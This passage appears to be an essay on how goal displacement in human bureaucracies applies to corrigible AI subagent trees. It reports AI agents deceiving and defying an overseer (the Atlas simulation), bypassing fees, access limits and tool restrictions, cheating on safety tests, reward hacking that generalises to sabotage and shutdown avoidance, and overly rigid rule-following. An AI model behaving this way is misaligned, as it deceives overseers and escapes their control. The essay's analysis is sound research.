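The sociologist Melvin Kohn tested part of the theory in *Bureaucratic Man* (1971), using a large survey of American men in civilian jobs. Contrary to the stereotype, he found that men who worked in bureaucratic organisations were slightly but consistently more intellectually flexible, open to new experience and inclined to value thinking for themselves. Their better education explained some of this, but Kohn attributed more of it to their working conditions, particularly job protection and more complex work.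 In his data, job security seemed to make men more open-minded, although Merton had blamed secure careers for making officials timid.

Kohn, however, measured bureaucracy by the number of levels of supervision, not the number of rules people had to follow. He also measured men's general outlook, and a man who is open-minded in an interview may still reject an incomplete form at work. His results are strong evidence against the idea that bureaucracies are full of rigid people, but weaker evidence against Merton's account of how a particular rule comes to defeat its purpose.

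In *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, Kohn and Schooler found that the complexity of a man's work influenced his thinking clearly more than his thinking influenced the complexity of his work. They argued that jobs have this effect mainly because they present demands that people must try to meet. This supports Merton's premise that organisations shape the minds of their members. It also suggests that the result depends on the work, so an organisation that gives people varied and difficult problems may make them more flexible.

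### What rules are good for

If the hospital's director abolished the rule about complete forms and told the clerk to use her judgement, some urgent patients would get their scans sooner. So might patients who know a consultant or complain persuasively. A clerk who treats every form alike protects the patients who have neither advantage. Merton recognised this protective effect, pointing out that rules bind superiors too and so protect their subordinates from arbitrary treatment. He also thought that officials' anger at nepotism and favouritism helped to keep the system impartial, even if the officials didn't intend that effect.

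Rules also let outsiders check what officials do. An auditor can count the incomplete forms that a clerk accepted, but would find it much harder to check whether she judged urgency well. Weber thought every act of a true bureaucracy should have a reason open to rational discussion, either a norm or a weighing of means against ends. Predictable conduct is just as useful in a tree of subagents, because a node can split a task sensibly only if it can roughly predict what the nodes below will do with their parts.

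Some writers on AI safety have proposed Weber's bureaucratic office as a model for controllable AI. Each system would have a narrow area of competence, be trained for it and follow general rules. A higher authority would give a system more power only after it had done well with less. The designers would knowingly give up some adaptability in exchange for control. On this view, human bureaucracies grow rigid largely because people have limited information and communicate slowly, whereas a machine could adopt a new rule immediately.

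Fast updating would address one common complaint, that some rules stay in force after everyone knows they are out of date. It wouldn't solve Merton's problem, which arises when nobody has foreseen the case and there is no new rule to adopt. Critics of the proposal also object that ambitious people have long risen through bureaucracies by exploiting their rules, and that a capable AI could do the same. This is a serious objection to using offices to contain an AI with aims of its own, but it has less force when the subagents are already corrigible. Weber himself described bureaucracy as a precision instrument that any dominant interest could use. His model can limit what each subagent does and make its work easier to inspect, but the subagent still needs some way to recognise when a rule no longer serves the director.

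### How training on rules can generalise

A subagent has no career to protect, but its developers may train it to be more cautious than most cases require because they can't foresee every case. This is a version of Merton's bridge problem.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a similar reason for relying less on rules. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document used in training that describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Fortune (2026) reported that the previous version was a list of principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. The new one explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. In its announcement, Anthropic grants that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but adds that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated or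 follow them too rigidly.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. The advice is usually sensible, but a user might already see a therapist every week and only want help with a difficult letter to her brother. If training rewards the recommendation even then, Claude may learn to care more about following rules than about helping people. It could then carry that attitude into tasks that have nothing to do with emotions.

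The reasoning resembles Merton's, except that it relies on generalisation where his relies on feeling. A model sees many examples in which following the rule also helps the user. These examples fit "help the user" and "follow the rule" equally well, so the model can't learn from them which of the two its trainers wanted. It can learn that only from the unusual cases in which following the rule doesn't help the user, and if the trainers reward compliance there too, they encourage it to learn the wrong one. Anthropic says it has come to believe that judgement is preferable, and warns that Claude won't always live up to the document. The argument makes ritualism in subagents plausible without showing how common or how strong it would be.

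Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for especially high-stakes behaviour. It also wants Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical conclusions for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or too little context.

A simulation that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described shows what can go wrong when an agent trusts its own judgement too far. An AI agent called Atlas, working for a fictional company, took its concerns to the chief executive, who reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Atlas was not corrigible, though some readers may think it was right. It let its overseer believe he had settled the matter and kept working against his decision,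 whereas the booking clerk, despite her faults, would have stopped.

### Serving a person instead of a text

A rule records what somebody wanted when she wrote it. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* describes an "act-based agent" that would instead act on what its overseer wants now. It would switch off when she presses the off button because she wants it to, so it would need no separate rule about shutdown. It would also follow her current wishes about how it works, which may include keeping her informed or asking before it does something she might regret.

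If such an agent had the clerk's job and the urgent referral arrived with one box empty, it would consider how the director would feel about a fortnight's delay and telephone the doctor. The rule would still be useful evidence of what she wanted, but the agent would have no reason to prefer it to better evidence. Christiano argues that an agent can predict some wishes, such as the wish not to be deceived, without a detailed model of the person, and that cleverer agents should predict them better. The director's view of the empty box seems about as easy to predict. Balchen's application would be harder, because the right answer depended on diplomacy as well as sympathy for the pilot. There the agent could fall back on a more predictable wish, that it refer the question to someone entitled to decide it.

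This is a good reason to expect less ritualism from corrigible subagents than from officials, but only when someone is available to answer. At three in the morning the director may be asleep, leaving the agent with only her instructions. It can follow them to the letter, guess what she would say or wait until she wakes up, and any of these may harm a patient. Hospitals write rules partly because staff can't call the director about every case.

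In a tree, most subagents also answer to another subagent. Suppose 340 of them work below the director in four levels, with four under each node. Each one meets a single case that its rules don't fit and asks its overseer. If every overseer below the director settles a share s of the questions it receives and passes the rest up, the number that reach her is

4 + 4²(1 − s) + 4³(1 − s)² + 4⁴(1 − s)³

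If overseers settle half the questions, she receives 60. If they settle nine in ten, she receives between six and seven. Each deeper level of the tree sends her more questions than the level above it when overseers settle less than three quarters of them, and fewer when they settle more.

The director can cope if her subagents settle most questions among themselves. But an overseer that settles nine questions in ten without her must rely on her earlier instructions or guess what she wants. The subagents near the bottom are then largely following other nodes' interpretations of her instructions. Each node may be sincerely trying to do what its overseer wants now, while that overseer wants only what the original instructions said.

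The director's own wishes can also be a problem. If an inspection is due next week, she may actually want the incomplete form sent back, and an agent that serves her present wishes will send it back. The agent can point out how this will harm the patient, but once she has decided, it is carrying out her ritualism rather than developing its own.

Training may also fail to produce the agent that Christiano describes. He concedes that corrigible reasoning may not be robust if an agent has to learn it. A subagent trained on many examples of asking for permission might learn to ask as a formality. It would send its overseer many needless questions and treat each answer as permission to stop thinking about the patient.

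### Agents that work around the rules

In several recent incidents, AI agents disregarded their restrictions, whereas Merton's theory would lead one to expect them to be too attached to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real-world harm.

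The report doesn't show how often agents behave like this. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. Tests may also misrepresent ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its performance substantially in opposite directions. This gives some support to the idea that agents handle restrictions better when they understand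 the reasons behind their task.

In an earlier essay, published in 1938, Merton classified the ways people respond to a society's goals and its approved means of reaching them. He used "innovators" for people who pursue the goal by means that others disapprove of, the opposite of ritualists, who keep to the means and give up on the goal. Claude resembled an innovator when it bypassed a fee to get its data.

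Both patterns can involve goal displacement, because the assigned task is only a means. A company that asks an agent to find some figures doesn't want them regardless of the harm done to get them, and the same is true of a hospital that wants complete forms. In September, Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. It found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they were given, although in some cases they attempted to stop the task. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. It kept pursuing the exercise but had lost sight of its purpose.

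Training incentives could explain why the failure takes this form. If the grader used in training checks only the answer, an agent that works around obstacles scores better than one that stops to report them. Human officials usually face the opposite incentive, since a clerk may lose her job for breaking a rule but keep it if she helps nobody. Neither incentive is inevitable, and a developer could reward an agent for stopping at the right moment.

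These incidents are weak evidence about trees of corrigible subagents. Each of the September incidents involved a single instance of Claude, so they were not caused by dividing work between agents. We also can't assume that such agents are corrigible. A corrigible agent would have reported the fee or the access limit and waited for instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, in which models from across the industry sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

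Anthropic responded partly with controls that don't depend on the agent's understanding. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model's attempts to escape its testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. These controls have the advantages of bureaucratic rules and suit restrictions that should hold in every case.

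It would be riskier to train agents to treat every restriction as absolute. That might stop them from getting around fees, but it would also reward compliance when following a rule defeats its purpose, and so might produce agents like the booking clerk. The hospital needs a subagent that will question an empty box on its own form and respect another organisation's charge for data. To treat the two rules differently, the subagent can't rely on their wording and has to know who made each rule and who may waive it. The director can make an exception to her own booking procedure, but she can't waive another organisation's fee.

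## Serving the measure instead of the mission

A rule prescribes how staff work, while a target sets a number to reach and mostly leaves the method to them. Suppose the hospital's director relaxes her booking rules and asks the head of scheduling to bring down the average wait. A doctor has five patients that day. Four need an hour each, and the fifth, a complicated case, needs four hours. If the doctor sees the complicated patient first, the others wait four, five, six and seven hours, and the average for all five is 4.4 hours. If she sees him last, the average is two hours. The hospital's figure improves, although she has done the same work in the same eight hours. If simple cases keep arriving, the complicated patient may never be seen.

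The average wait is a proxy, an easily counted substitute for a result that is hard to observe. The director wanted shorter waits without harm to patients, but harm may appear months later or in another hospital's records. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, describe how evaluators of public agencies count outputs, such as inspections, because it is hard to judge how much an agency has done to prevent discrimination or protect the environment. *Holding accountability to account* describes a similar complaint in a 1938 book by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, who concluded that numbers were mostly unsuitable for judging police, libraries and other city services. The services had several purposes, which were hard to define and to weigh against each other, and nobody could tell whether a city did well through effort or through easier conditions.

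The economist Charles Goodhart, reflecting on Britain's attempts to control inflation through the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Both Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe a measure becoming less informative, but Campbell's also covers damage to the work itself, such as when a patient never reaches the front of the queue.

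### Interviews, waiting times and test scores

The classic case comes from *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), for which the sociologist Peter Blau observed staff at two government agencies. One was an employment office that existed to place people in jobs but judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. According to Martin's summary of a 1956 review by V. F. Ridgway, interviewers in such an office rushed through their interviews and placed very few applicants. Austin (1996) points out in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* that interviewing, however earnest, achieves nothing if nobody contacts employers. After the office began counting placements too, Blau found that some interviewers hid job openings from their colleagues so that they could fill them themselves. Close observation of one office can show how the mechanism works, but not how common it is.

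In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied a much larger case. From 2001 the English health service gave each organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such system, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with its neighbours as well as with its own past.

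The reported results were impressive. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patients on waiting lists in England had waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

Bevan and Hood then collected what audits, inspections and surveys had found behind these figures:

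- Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of them, inspectors found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
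- Nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, but their figures give a partial answer. When official records showed 90 per cent of emergency patients seen within four hours at most hospitals, only 69 per cent of patients in a survey reported waiting less than that. Two years later the figures were 96 and 77 per cent. The records made the hospitals look better than the survey did in both years, but patients also reported a clear improvement. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research,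 had no doubt that the targets had worked, because waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". He may be right about waiting times, but those were what the government had chosen to measure. A separate study of critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and how well it treated these patients.

Texas judged its schools by their pupils' scores on a state test. A school could raise its average by teaching better or by testing fewer weak pupils. Bohte and Meier treated exemptions from the test as a sign of what they called organisational cheating. The sign is imperfect because some pupils with disabilities or little English have good reason not to sit the test, and a count of exemptions doesn't separate them from pupils the school exempted to raise its average.

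*Accountability Texas-style* (2012) followed pupils in a large urban district in Texas and found that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test. The schools' gains on that test did not appear on another test that carried no rewards or penalties. Choi linked the school and employment records of all Texas public-school pupils from 1994 to 2019. When the state began to count pupils in special education towards a school's rating, schools exempted more of them from testing, particularly those with low past scores. The exemptions also harmed these pupils, who were later less likely to finish high school or have a job.

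### Honest effort, gaming and false records

These cases include three kinds of behaviour. Officials may honestly reallocate effort to what the organisation counts, as when an interviewer fits in more interviews. They may game the measure by meeting it in a way they know defeats its purpose, as when a hospital renames its trolleys. Or they may falsify the record, as when an ambulance manager changes nine minutes to eight.

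The boundaries can be hard to draw. *Below the bubble* describes a Texas elementary school whose teachers gave extra help to "bubble kids", the pupils just below the pass mark. Helping a child pass a test is ordinary teaching. But the teachers also referred other pupils to special education to protect the school's rating. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly than the definition above, to include letting unmeasured work get worse.

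Corrigible subagents would not falsify records, because that would misinform their overseers. They would rarely game a measure whose purpose they understood. Honest reallocation is harder to rule out, since a subagent told to shorten the average wait is doing its job when it does so. It is also not the mildest of the three, because the eye clinic could have kept accurate records while moving appointments from existing patients to new ones, and the 25 patients would still have lost their sight.

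*Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) likewise argues that measurement can do harm even when people have the best intentions. One reason, from a remark by Ridgway that Austin quotes, is that staff probably read a measure as defining the important parts of the job, even if managers introduce it only for information. A subagent that receives a number and no explanation has even less information about what the number is for.

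### Ten hours and two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks but whose employer can measure only some of them. A simple version of it has an employee at the eye clinic with ten hours to divide between new patients and follow-ups. Let t₁ and t₂ be the hours she spends on each. The two tasks are equally valuable, and each is worth the square root of the time she gives it, so the first hour on either does more good than the tenth:

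V = √t₁ + √t₂, with t₁ + t₂ = 10

An even split is best and gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. Suppose the clinic pays her a bonus for results with new patients but can't measure follow-ups. If she doesn't mind which work she does, even a tiny bonus moves all ten hours to new patients, and the value falls to √10 ≈ 3.16. The clinic pays more and loses 29 per cent of the benefit. If it instead pays her a fixed wage and asks her to divide her time evenly, she has no reason to refuse, and the value returns to 4.47. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work.

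The clinic might instead find a way to measure follow-ups. If it pays b₁ for each unit of value from new patients and b₂ for each unit from follow-ups, she earns most by choosing

t₁/t₂ = (b₁/b₂)²

If the clinic mistakenly pays twice as much for new patients, she spends eight hours on them and two on follow-ups, and the value is 4.24, only 5 per cent below the best. In this example, giving a measure the wrong weight does far less damage than leaving it out. This supports adding a second measure only if that measure tracks real value, and a count of follow-up appointments might only encourage short ones. Bevan and Hood conclude from the original model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

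The employee in this example never lies and is equally willing to do either task, so she resembles a corrigible subagent more closely than most people in the sociological cases do. But a corrigible subagent would get no bonus. It is in effect on a fixed wage, and the model predicts that such a worker will divide her time as the director asks. The economic argument for goal displacement is therefore much weaker while the tree is running.

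### How the measure returns

The hospital's root still has to choose among the plans it receives. Suppose one in ten of the scheduling subagent's draft plans puts complicated patients last. The subagent intends no harm and hasn't noticed the effect, because it knows how long each appointment takes but not who gets worse while waiting. If the root asks for one plan, the chance of a harmful one is 10 per cent. If it asks for ten and picks the one with the lowest average wait, the harmful kind wins whenever there is one among the ten, since putting long cases last is exactly what lowers the average. The chance is now

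1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

With twenty drafts, it is 88 per cent. The root asked for more plans as a precaution, and this would have been one if the root had a better way of judging them. No agent here has a private interest or has reported anything false.

Distillation then makes the problem permanent. If the next model copies the group's answers perfectly, 65 per cent of its first drafts put complicated patients last. If the root again chooses the best of ten, more than 99.99 per cent of the chosen drafts do. Copying alone would have left the proportion at 10 per cent, so the whole increase came from choosing by the average. After two rounds, a minor fault in one subagent's drafts has become the hospital's standard way of scheduling. A real root would probably vary its criteria, and somebody might notice that complicated patients were being put last.

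Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem without a root agent. A developer might train the scheduling subagent on thousands of simulated clinic days, using the average wait as the score. Training strengthens whatever the subagent did on the days that scored well, and in the five-patient clinic it scores far better by putting the long case last. After the developer installs it in the tree, the subagent has no score to pursue, but it still schedules that way and may sincerely tell the director that this is good scheduling. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward in a way its designers did not want.

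Organisations have a slower version of this process. Bevan and Hood sort health-service staff by motive. "Saints" report their own failures to the authorities, as a London hospital did in 2000 when it suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the authorities' aims but will game a target when they have reason and opportunity. Bevan and Hood suspect that saints gradually turn into gamers as they learn that honesty hurts them. Corrigible subagents are meant to report their own failures as saints do. Training that gives honest reports lower scores would change them more directly than disappointment changes a hospital manager, even though they can't resent a poor rating.

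This might happen by accident. Austin distinguishes measures that managers use to motivate people from those they use only to learn what is going on. The same number can serve either purpose, and the system's designer can seldom control what others do with it later. The director might record average waits only for her own information, but they become a target if a developer later trains the next model on the plans with the best recorded averages.

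### Models that pass the test and miss the task

Current models often satisfy a test without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It did not prompt any model to cheat. Another language model reviewed the full record of each run and may have missed cases, so AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These models knew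 the rules, so stating them more clearly would probably not have been enough.

Other cases resemble the Texas schools, where scores rose without the learning they were meant to measure. NIST, the American standards agency, has found agents solving evaluation tasks with information that the evaluators didn't intend them to have and that they wouldn't have in a realistic setting. An agent may pass every test by looking up the known fix for a software bug, but its score then doesn't measure how well it can handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

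The agents in all these tests may not have been corrigible to begin with. Reward hacking could also make a corrigible agent less corrigible, which would be more worrying for amplification. Two controlled studies from 2025 support this possibility. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of gaming a grader in low-stakes tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models went on to game new tasks and to prefer graders who knew less. GPT-4.1, the most capable of them, also gave harmful answers unrelated to the training tasks and tried to avoid being shut down. However, the models learned to hack by copying examples the researchers had written for the study, not by discovering hacks during training.

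*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more willing to deceive people and to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

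The same study found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. The harm seems to have come less from the shortcuts themselves than from the model learning to take them against its trainers' wishes. Anthropic feared the same kind of generalisation from training on rigid rules. In the hospital, a badly chosen score might produce bad timetables and also make the next model no longer corrigible, which could break the step in the induction on which everything else depends. Neither study trained a tree of subagents or began with an agent known to be corrigible, so it is unknown how far the effect would extend to that case.

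### Reporting the gap

Defenders of corrigibility have a good reply to much of this. If a corrigible scheduling subagent saw complicated patients moving to the back of the queue, it would tell the root that patients were no better off even though the average was improving. The root would then change the measure, and the director would get the plan she wanted.

For this to work, the subagent has to know both the mission and the measure, and have enough medical information to recognise the harm. AISI's results show that it also has to recognise its own shortcuts as shortcuts. According to The Next Web, when evaluators asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A corrigible agent should do better, but this needs to be tested separately.

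Even a subagent that usually reports the gap could lose the habit in training. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten of its harmful plans and marks them with a warning, and the root discards every marked plan. Only 1 per cent of drafts are now harmful and unmarked, so choosing the best of ten gives a harmful plan about 10 per cent of the time instead of 65. But if the next model learns only from the plans the root accepts, it never sees an example of a warning and may stop giving them. The proportion of harmful plans would then rise to 63 per cent in the following round, whereas it would stay at around 10 per cent if the model still recognised and marked nine in ten.

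The developer can avoid this by keeping the discarded plans and their warnings in the training data and rewarding the subagent for correct warnings. Somebody then has to decide which warnings are correct. If the developer only counts warnings, subagents will learn to produce them whether or not they are correct, much as Blau's interviewers produced interviews.

Bevan and Hood recommended that the health service audit the data behind its targets, keep some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when, and send people to look at hospitals in person. The director could likewise pick a few plans at random, including some with excellent averages, and ask a ward doctor what would happen to each patient. This would be slow, so she could check only a small fraction of the tree's work. But unlike the root and the training score, the doctor's judgment would be based on what happens to the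 patients.

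## Dividing a task into parts that lose sight of the whole

The hospital's root agent had given the timetable to one subagent and the patients' records to another. The scheduling subagent had data on how long each appointment took but not on who got worse while waiting, so it put complicated patients last. In human organisations too, people who work mainly on one part of a task often come to judge the whole by that part, and their subgoal then becomes an end in itself.

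### Departments and their subgoals

James March and Herbert Simon gave the classic explanation in *Organizations* (1958). Managers split the mission into subgoals and assign each to a department. The people there notice whatever fits their existing picture of the work and explain away what doesn't. They talk mainly to one another, which reinforces that picture. The division of labour also determines what information reaches them, since complaints go to the complaints office and invoices go to accounts.

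Some of this narrowing is deliberate. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and Organizations* that organisations cope with limited attention by making tasks less dependent on each other, so that each worker has fewer things to watch. According to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), Simon listed specialisation among five ways an organisation influences its members, along with standard practices, authority, communication and training. Assigning someone a task influences what that person will think about, even without a reward or threat.

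Suppose a hospital director asks the manager of a surgical ward to free beds. The manager sends 100 patients home a day early, which saves 100 bed-days. Twelve of them fall ill at home and come back, and each spends nine days on a different ward. The hospital has used 108 bed-days to save 100, but the manager's figures show only the saving. He gains nothing from the mistake, and a manager who cared only about patients would make it too if the readmissions never appeared in his reports.

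DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested the idea in 1958 with 23 executives from a large manufacturing company who were attending a training course. Each read the same long case about a steel company and wrote down the most important problem for its new president to deal with. Five of the six sales executives chose a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives chose a problem with how the company was organised. None of them had a stake in the steel company, and they were asked to think like its president, so departmental self-interest is a poor explanation for their choices.

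The sample was tiny. If an executive's department made no difference, chance alone would favour the sales group by this much about one time in thirty. Later studies also disagreed. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995) found that executives' past area of work had no effect on which changes they noticed in their companies' surroundings.

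In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and a later one by Walsh that had reached a different conclusion. They attributed the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers saw more broadly when researchers encouraged them to name more problems, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked only for the most important one. Experience in an area was also associated more often with overlooking problems than with noticing them. The original result may therefore reflect what people put first more than what they are able to see. This is encouraging for designers of subagent trees, because asking each subagent for a second and third problem takes little extra work.

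Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency for regional development, and concluded that delegation gives departments interests of their own. Over years of narrow work, specialists can become better at their part and more committed to it. Their department then competes with others and develops a doctrine that its part is essential to the mission. Recruits learn the doctrine as part of the job, and decisions start to depend on which department is winning.

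The early steps of Selznick's account require only specialisation and limited attention, so they could occur among subagents. The later steps involve budgets, posts and loyalties, which corrigible subagents lack. But a recruit can sincerely believe a department's doctrine without profiting from it, and a model could likewise learn a doctrine from its training data.

*Multi-agent AI systems are organizations* makes the broader claim that every goal-directed system, whatever it is made of, has to solve the same problems of organising. It cites as evidence that the failures in the 1,642 traces that Cemri and colleagues collected fit these problems almost perfectly. But categories this general would probably fit most failures of most groups, and the fit doesn't show that people and agents fail for the same reasons.

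### Wei Dai on small pieces

Amplification adds another reason to divide tasks, one that human organisations rarely have. A long or strange input might mislead or manipulate the person who answers it, and a model trained on her answers would learn from the bad ones. Christiano therefore considered splitting tasks until each person saw only a small piece. He accepted that the group would lose some abilities, and called the result an "impoverished overseer", who could respond only to the billion most common queries.

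In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that corrigibility might be one of the abilities lost when a task is divided. He compared it to translation. A skilled translator knows far more than she can explain, and she can use that knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence with its context. If she gets one word at a time, most of her skill is useless. A person's sense of how to be helpful and keep someone else in control may work the same way.

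Wei Dai tried to list what he did when he was being corrigible. He built a picture of the user from everything he knew about her and about people in general, and used it to work out what her request meant. He then looked for a course of action that balanced the request against her values and, above all, kept her in control. Much of this relies on judgement that people can't put into words. A node that gets only a fragment of the task would interpret it too literally, and might not detect that the words were ambiguous.

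Suppose the director asks for shorter waits "without harming patients". A person who reads the whole request can use a lifetime's experience to understand what a hospital director means by harm. A node that receives only the question "Which order of these five appointments gives the lowest average wait?" may have the same experience, but the question gives it no reason to use it. Yudkowsky worried that no node would understand the group's plan, while Wei Dai worries that a node may not understand even its own part.

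Wei Dai considered whether a large enough group of these literal-minded nodes might learn about language and helpfulness from books, recordings and questions to people outside, and then use that knowledge to split tasks better. But he couldn't see what such a group would add to ordinary machine learning from the same material. The original dilemma would also return, because large questions could corrupt the people outside and small ones would not draw out what they knew. He concluded that corrigibility could not be learned safely, at least in any way that was clear to him.

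Christiano replied in the comments that Wei Dai had run together two kinds of failure. In Wei Dai's example, he asks an AI to make money and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing that he would think this wrong. Christiano called this incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible if, for example, it hid the hacking because it knew Wei Dai would otherwise correct it. Because an AI has to do something to be incorrigible in this sense, Christiano thought designers had a better chance of preventing incorrigibility than of preventing every misunderstanding. He hoped for a small core of reasoning that never worked against correction and became better at understanding people as amplification enlarged it.

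Christiano also thought that each question should include the wish to remain corrigible. A node making the user some toast should ask for the fastest way to do so corrigibly, or for the advantages and drawbacks of each method as well as its speed, but never just for the fastest way. Similarly, asking "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" leaves room for checking the guess, whereas an answer to "What behaviour is best according to these values?" could treat the guess as final. He expected this approach to require a larger tree for the same performance, and thought it looked feasible but wasn't sure.

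Wei Dai added a note to his post saying that he had not used "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did. But he pointed out that Christiano's own definition included helping people make better decisions and keep control of their resources, which seems to require understanding them about as well as another person would. Christiano explained that he meant the AI should help as well as it could, however limited its ability. He called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current best guess.

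This makes it easier to defend the claim that corrigibility survives amplification, but it also makes corrigibility less useful against goal displacement. A subagent that neglects complicated patients out of ignorance still counts as corrigible. Here, as in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano didn't claim that a group would automatically inherit its members' alignment.

Another commenter, William, said that nodes that see a lot might be competent but end up working against the user, while nodes that see little might be safe but too incompetent to produce good outcomes. He didn't know whether an acceptable middle existed. He suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing training to help the overseer spot ambiguities even in small questions. Wei Dai replied that people who followed such training would be acting as "human transistors", and asked why one shouldn't program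 a computer to do the same. Christiano answered that people with small inputs could still do much more than hand-written code, and that amplification might make a very slow procedure fast enough to compete. He and Wei Dai both wanted further work on the question, and neither had evidence that would settle it.

### One model, alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of twelve tasks to one model working alone and to a team of copies of that model, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

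Shen and colleagues gave a simulated consultancy ten tasks, each modelled on an enforcement action by a different American federal agency. In each task, a client asks for a business plan, and agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern email one another until a communication director writes the proposal. One client is a bank that wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and mentions that its most profitable customers include poor households and minority communities who keep extending their loans. The researchers compared the consultancy with a single agent. To make the comparison fairer, they gave that agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them.

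Seven language models scored the proposals for business value and ethics. For business value, they used criteria from consulting competitions, such as whether the plan was specific and how much money it would make. For ethics, they used eight criteria adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, including privacy, discrimination and cruelty. The business criteria penalised proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the scoring method itself created some of the trade-off between business value and ethics.

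A simulated software team did the remaining two tasks, with a project manager splitting the work among coders who approved one another's changes. One task was to write a program that recommended 50 news articles. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and measured the results. The news program scored well on business if its articles attracted many views and well on ethics if few of them were misinformation, but the researchers had given false articles more views on average. The hospital program had to keep costs down without missing cases of sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

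On average, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. For the bank's request, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. It refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing, with paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

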